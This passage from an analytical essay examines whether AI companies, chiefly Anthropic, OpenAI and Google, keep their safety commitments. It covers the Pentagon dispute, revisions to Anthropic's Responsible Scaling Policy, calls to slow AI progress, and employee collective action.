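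In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. But in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why".

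Anthropic set these limits before the government punished it for them and kept them afterwards. This meets the test for the protection hypothesis better than anything else in the three companies' records. Refusing the Pentagon may well have also helped Anthropic recruit, since Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. But the company could not have known that better recruiting would make up for the lost business.

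Control over researchers played little visible part in the decision. Anthropic's leaders wrote the restrictions into contracts and didn't need to assign anyone to a project or block a paper. Hiring people who share the mission may have helped indirectly, because giving in would have angered those employees, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

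Anthropic gave up a different promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was first published in September 2023 and describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks. PC Gamer quotes an early passage saying the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, three days before the government's orders against the company.

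Anthropic publishes a record of its revisions to the policy, which makes the changes unusually easy to track. The table draws on that record, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and on an independent analysis, Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter or was new |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements instead of three; a broader exception for when rivals lack similar safeguards | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
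| March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Nothing major |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause; stronger future security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Regular risk reports, public safety goals, and outside review in some cases |
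| April 2026 (two revisions) | Nothing major | A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside review; the company says it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| July 2026 | Only 200 or more staff must receive the full risk reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance | A duty to disclose that the public version has redactions |

Anthropic made the May 2025 revision in the same month it first put the security standard into effect. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that those who could added little to the risks the standard addressed. That may be right, but rewording a requirement just before having to meet it is what the drift hypothesis predicts.

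The July 2026 revision also clarified the threshold at which AI counts as having automated AI research. Anthropic will not consider it crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays steady because other sources of progress have slowed. Crossing the threshold can trigger outside review and, in some circumstances, a duty to delay. Two months later, Dario Amodei wrote that AI's ability to build its successors was drastically speeding up progress. But Anthropic has since invited METR in without waiting for the threshold, which makes it less likely that the clarification was meant to avoid scrutiny.

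Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for dropping the commitment to pause: tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than safety, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped, careless ones would set the pace of development. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

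Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but later viewed it more favourably. Since 2024 a footnote in the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones, so the promise was already conditional. A strict rule also gave the company a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold. They think admitting this is better than keeping a promise that nobody will follow, and they note that existing safeguards stayed in place. But they also say that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers believe the company broke its word.

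Strictly speaking, this was a revision. Anthropic published the change and explained why before it reached the higher levels of risk. However, the company says it had already recognised its main reason in 2023, which was that one developer would probably struggle to provide the later safeguards alone. It learned afterwards that governments had not stepped in to help.

That could justify a conditional promise, but the new policy reverses the condition. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is likely to be often, it now defaults to the weaker safeguards instead of the stronger ones.

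Employees have little formal power over such revisions. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and under the policy no non-disparagement clause may stop them from raising safety concerns. But reporting a breach doesn't help an employee who objects to a change the board has already approved.

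### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the whole industry to slow down, citing the rapid progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic unilaterally pledged to admit outside evaluators, but the rest of the plan depended on others. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement.

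Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer slowed down equally, the leader would stay ahead. Amodei may be completely sincere, but a call for everyone to slow down is weak evidence of the leading company's values because it requires little sacrifice from that company.

In late November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. If Anthropic is three months ahead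 of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would erase about half its lead. Companies also delay training for ordinary technical reasons, so Amodei's explanation would be more credible if METR's staff inside Anthropic confirmed it.

In February Anthropic had warned that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and by November it had delayed a model by six weeks on its own. The two positions are compatible, because the delay was much shorter than an open-ended pause and the policy still allows extra caution. But caution at Anthropic now depends more on its leaders' judgement in each case than on a rule. Careful leaders can use that discretion well, but if their successors are less careful, they could stop taking extra precautions without changing the policy.

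Anthropic's critics and defenders can both cite many examples. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes an exchange between Amodei and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei pointed to costly choices such as delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and supporting California's SB 53. Calvin's list included $500 billion of computing deals, the abandoned commitment to pause, and a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. After criticism of the draft, Amodei wrote in the November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The critics may have had some influence, though Amodei doesn't credit them in the essay.

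### Employees acting together

Employees who organise are a check on a company, independent of its managers and the universities. The largest recent example is the July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories. Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the petition asked for US support in developing the tools to slow AI progress, not for an immediate pause.

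The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Altman did not sign but said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down, as AFP's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

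The petition had a lot of support from management and hardly challenged the companies. It asked the government to act and required nothing of the signatories' employers. It was probably useful because it showed worried employees how many others agreed with them. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). If they are right, staff at one company can't solve the problem by persuading their own managers, so a petition across companies makes more sense.

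Google's employees made a harder demand, that their employer give up business. They succeeded in 2018 with 4,000 signatories, nearly 5 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet. They failed in 2026 with about 600, or about 0.3 per cent. Google had dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, which may have discouraged others from signing in 2026.

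The London union drive could give DeepMind's staff more lasting influence, but the law limits what a union can demand. A British union gains a right to negotiate only if the employer recognises it voluntarily or a public body orders the employer to. Compulsory recognition covers pay, hours and holidays, but not the company's choice of customers. A strike against a military contract might also lack legal protection, because the dispute has to be mainly about working conditions. The union could more easily present a demand that individual researchers be able to refuse military projects as a dispute about their duties.

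Collective action doesn't always favour caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The staff may have been right about the board, which explained itself poorly, but they also had shares whose value depended on the company's survival. This was probably the most effective collective action by AI researchers so far, and it defeated the board that was supposed to hold the chief executive to OpenAI's mission.

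### What caused the changes

If companies drift from their stated safety values because they control their researchers, then more freedom for those researchers should have changed the companies' decisions. The table gives a rough judgement of whether it would have changed each one.

| Decision | Who decided | Likely main influence | Would freer researchers have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withheld promised computing power | Senior managers | Competition for chips | Probably not, unless they also controlled the chips |
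| OpenAI allowed itself to match weaker rivals | OpenAI's leaders | Competition | Possibly, by criticising the draft publicly |
| Google dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance | Google's executives | Governments and rivals | Probably not, since staff objected openly |
| Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Anthropic's leaders | The founders' convictions | Probably not, since most would have agreed |
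| Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause | The board, on a proposal from management | Competition and weak regulation | Possibly, by criticising the draft publicly |
| Anthropic delayed its next model | Anthropic's leaders | Concern about security and alignment | Probably not |

Competition explains more of these decisions than control over research does. Investors' influence leaves fewer public traces, because it works mostly through the need to raise money for the next model. Control over researchers may still have affected how much people knew. If publication review or fear of dismissal kept doubts about a safeguard private, the board would have revised its policy with less evidence, and outsiders would have had less reason to object.

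These are also only three companies, facing many of the same pressures at the same time. Even if someone could rank them by how tightly they control research and by how well they keep promises, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six. There is no comparison group of similar developers whose researchers have academic freedom.

The cases are a biased sample because newspapers report broken promises and dramatic refusals more than promises kept. Anthropic, for example, has drawn little attention for maintaining its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Broader scorecards reduce this bias a little. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. But the scores used public information, so they partly measure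 how much each company discloses.

Scorecards are also a poor measure of companies that promise little, since a developer with few commitments has few to break. A better record would list every dated commitment when a company makes it, including the dull ones, and check each at fixed intervals. It would keep the original wording after a revision, so a company could not improve its score by lowering its standards.
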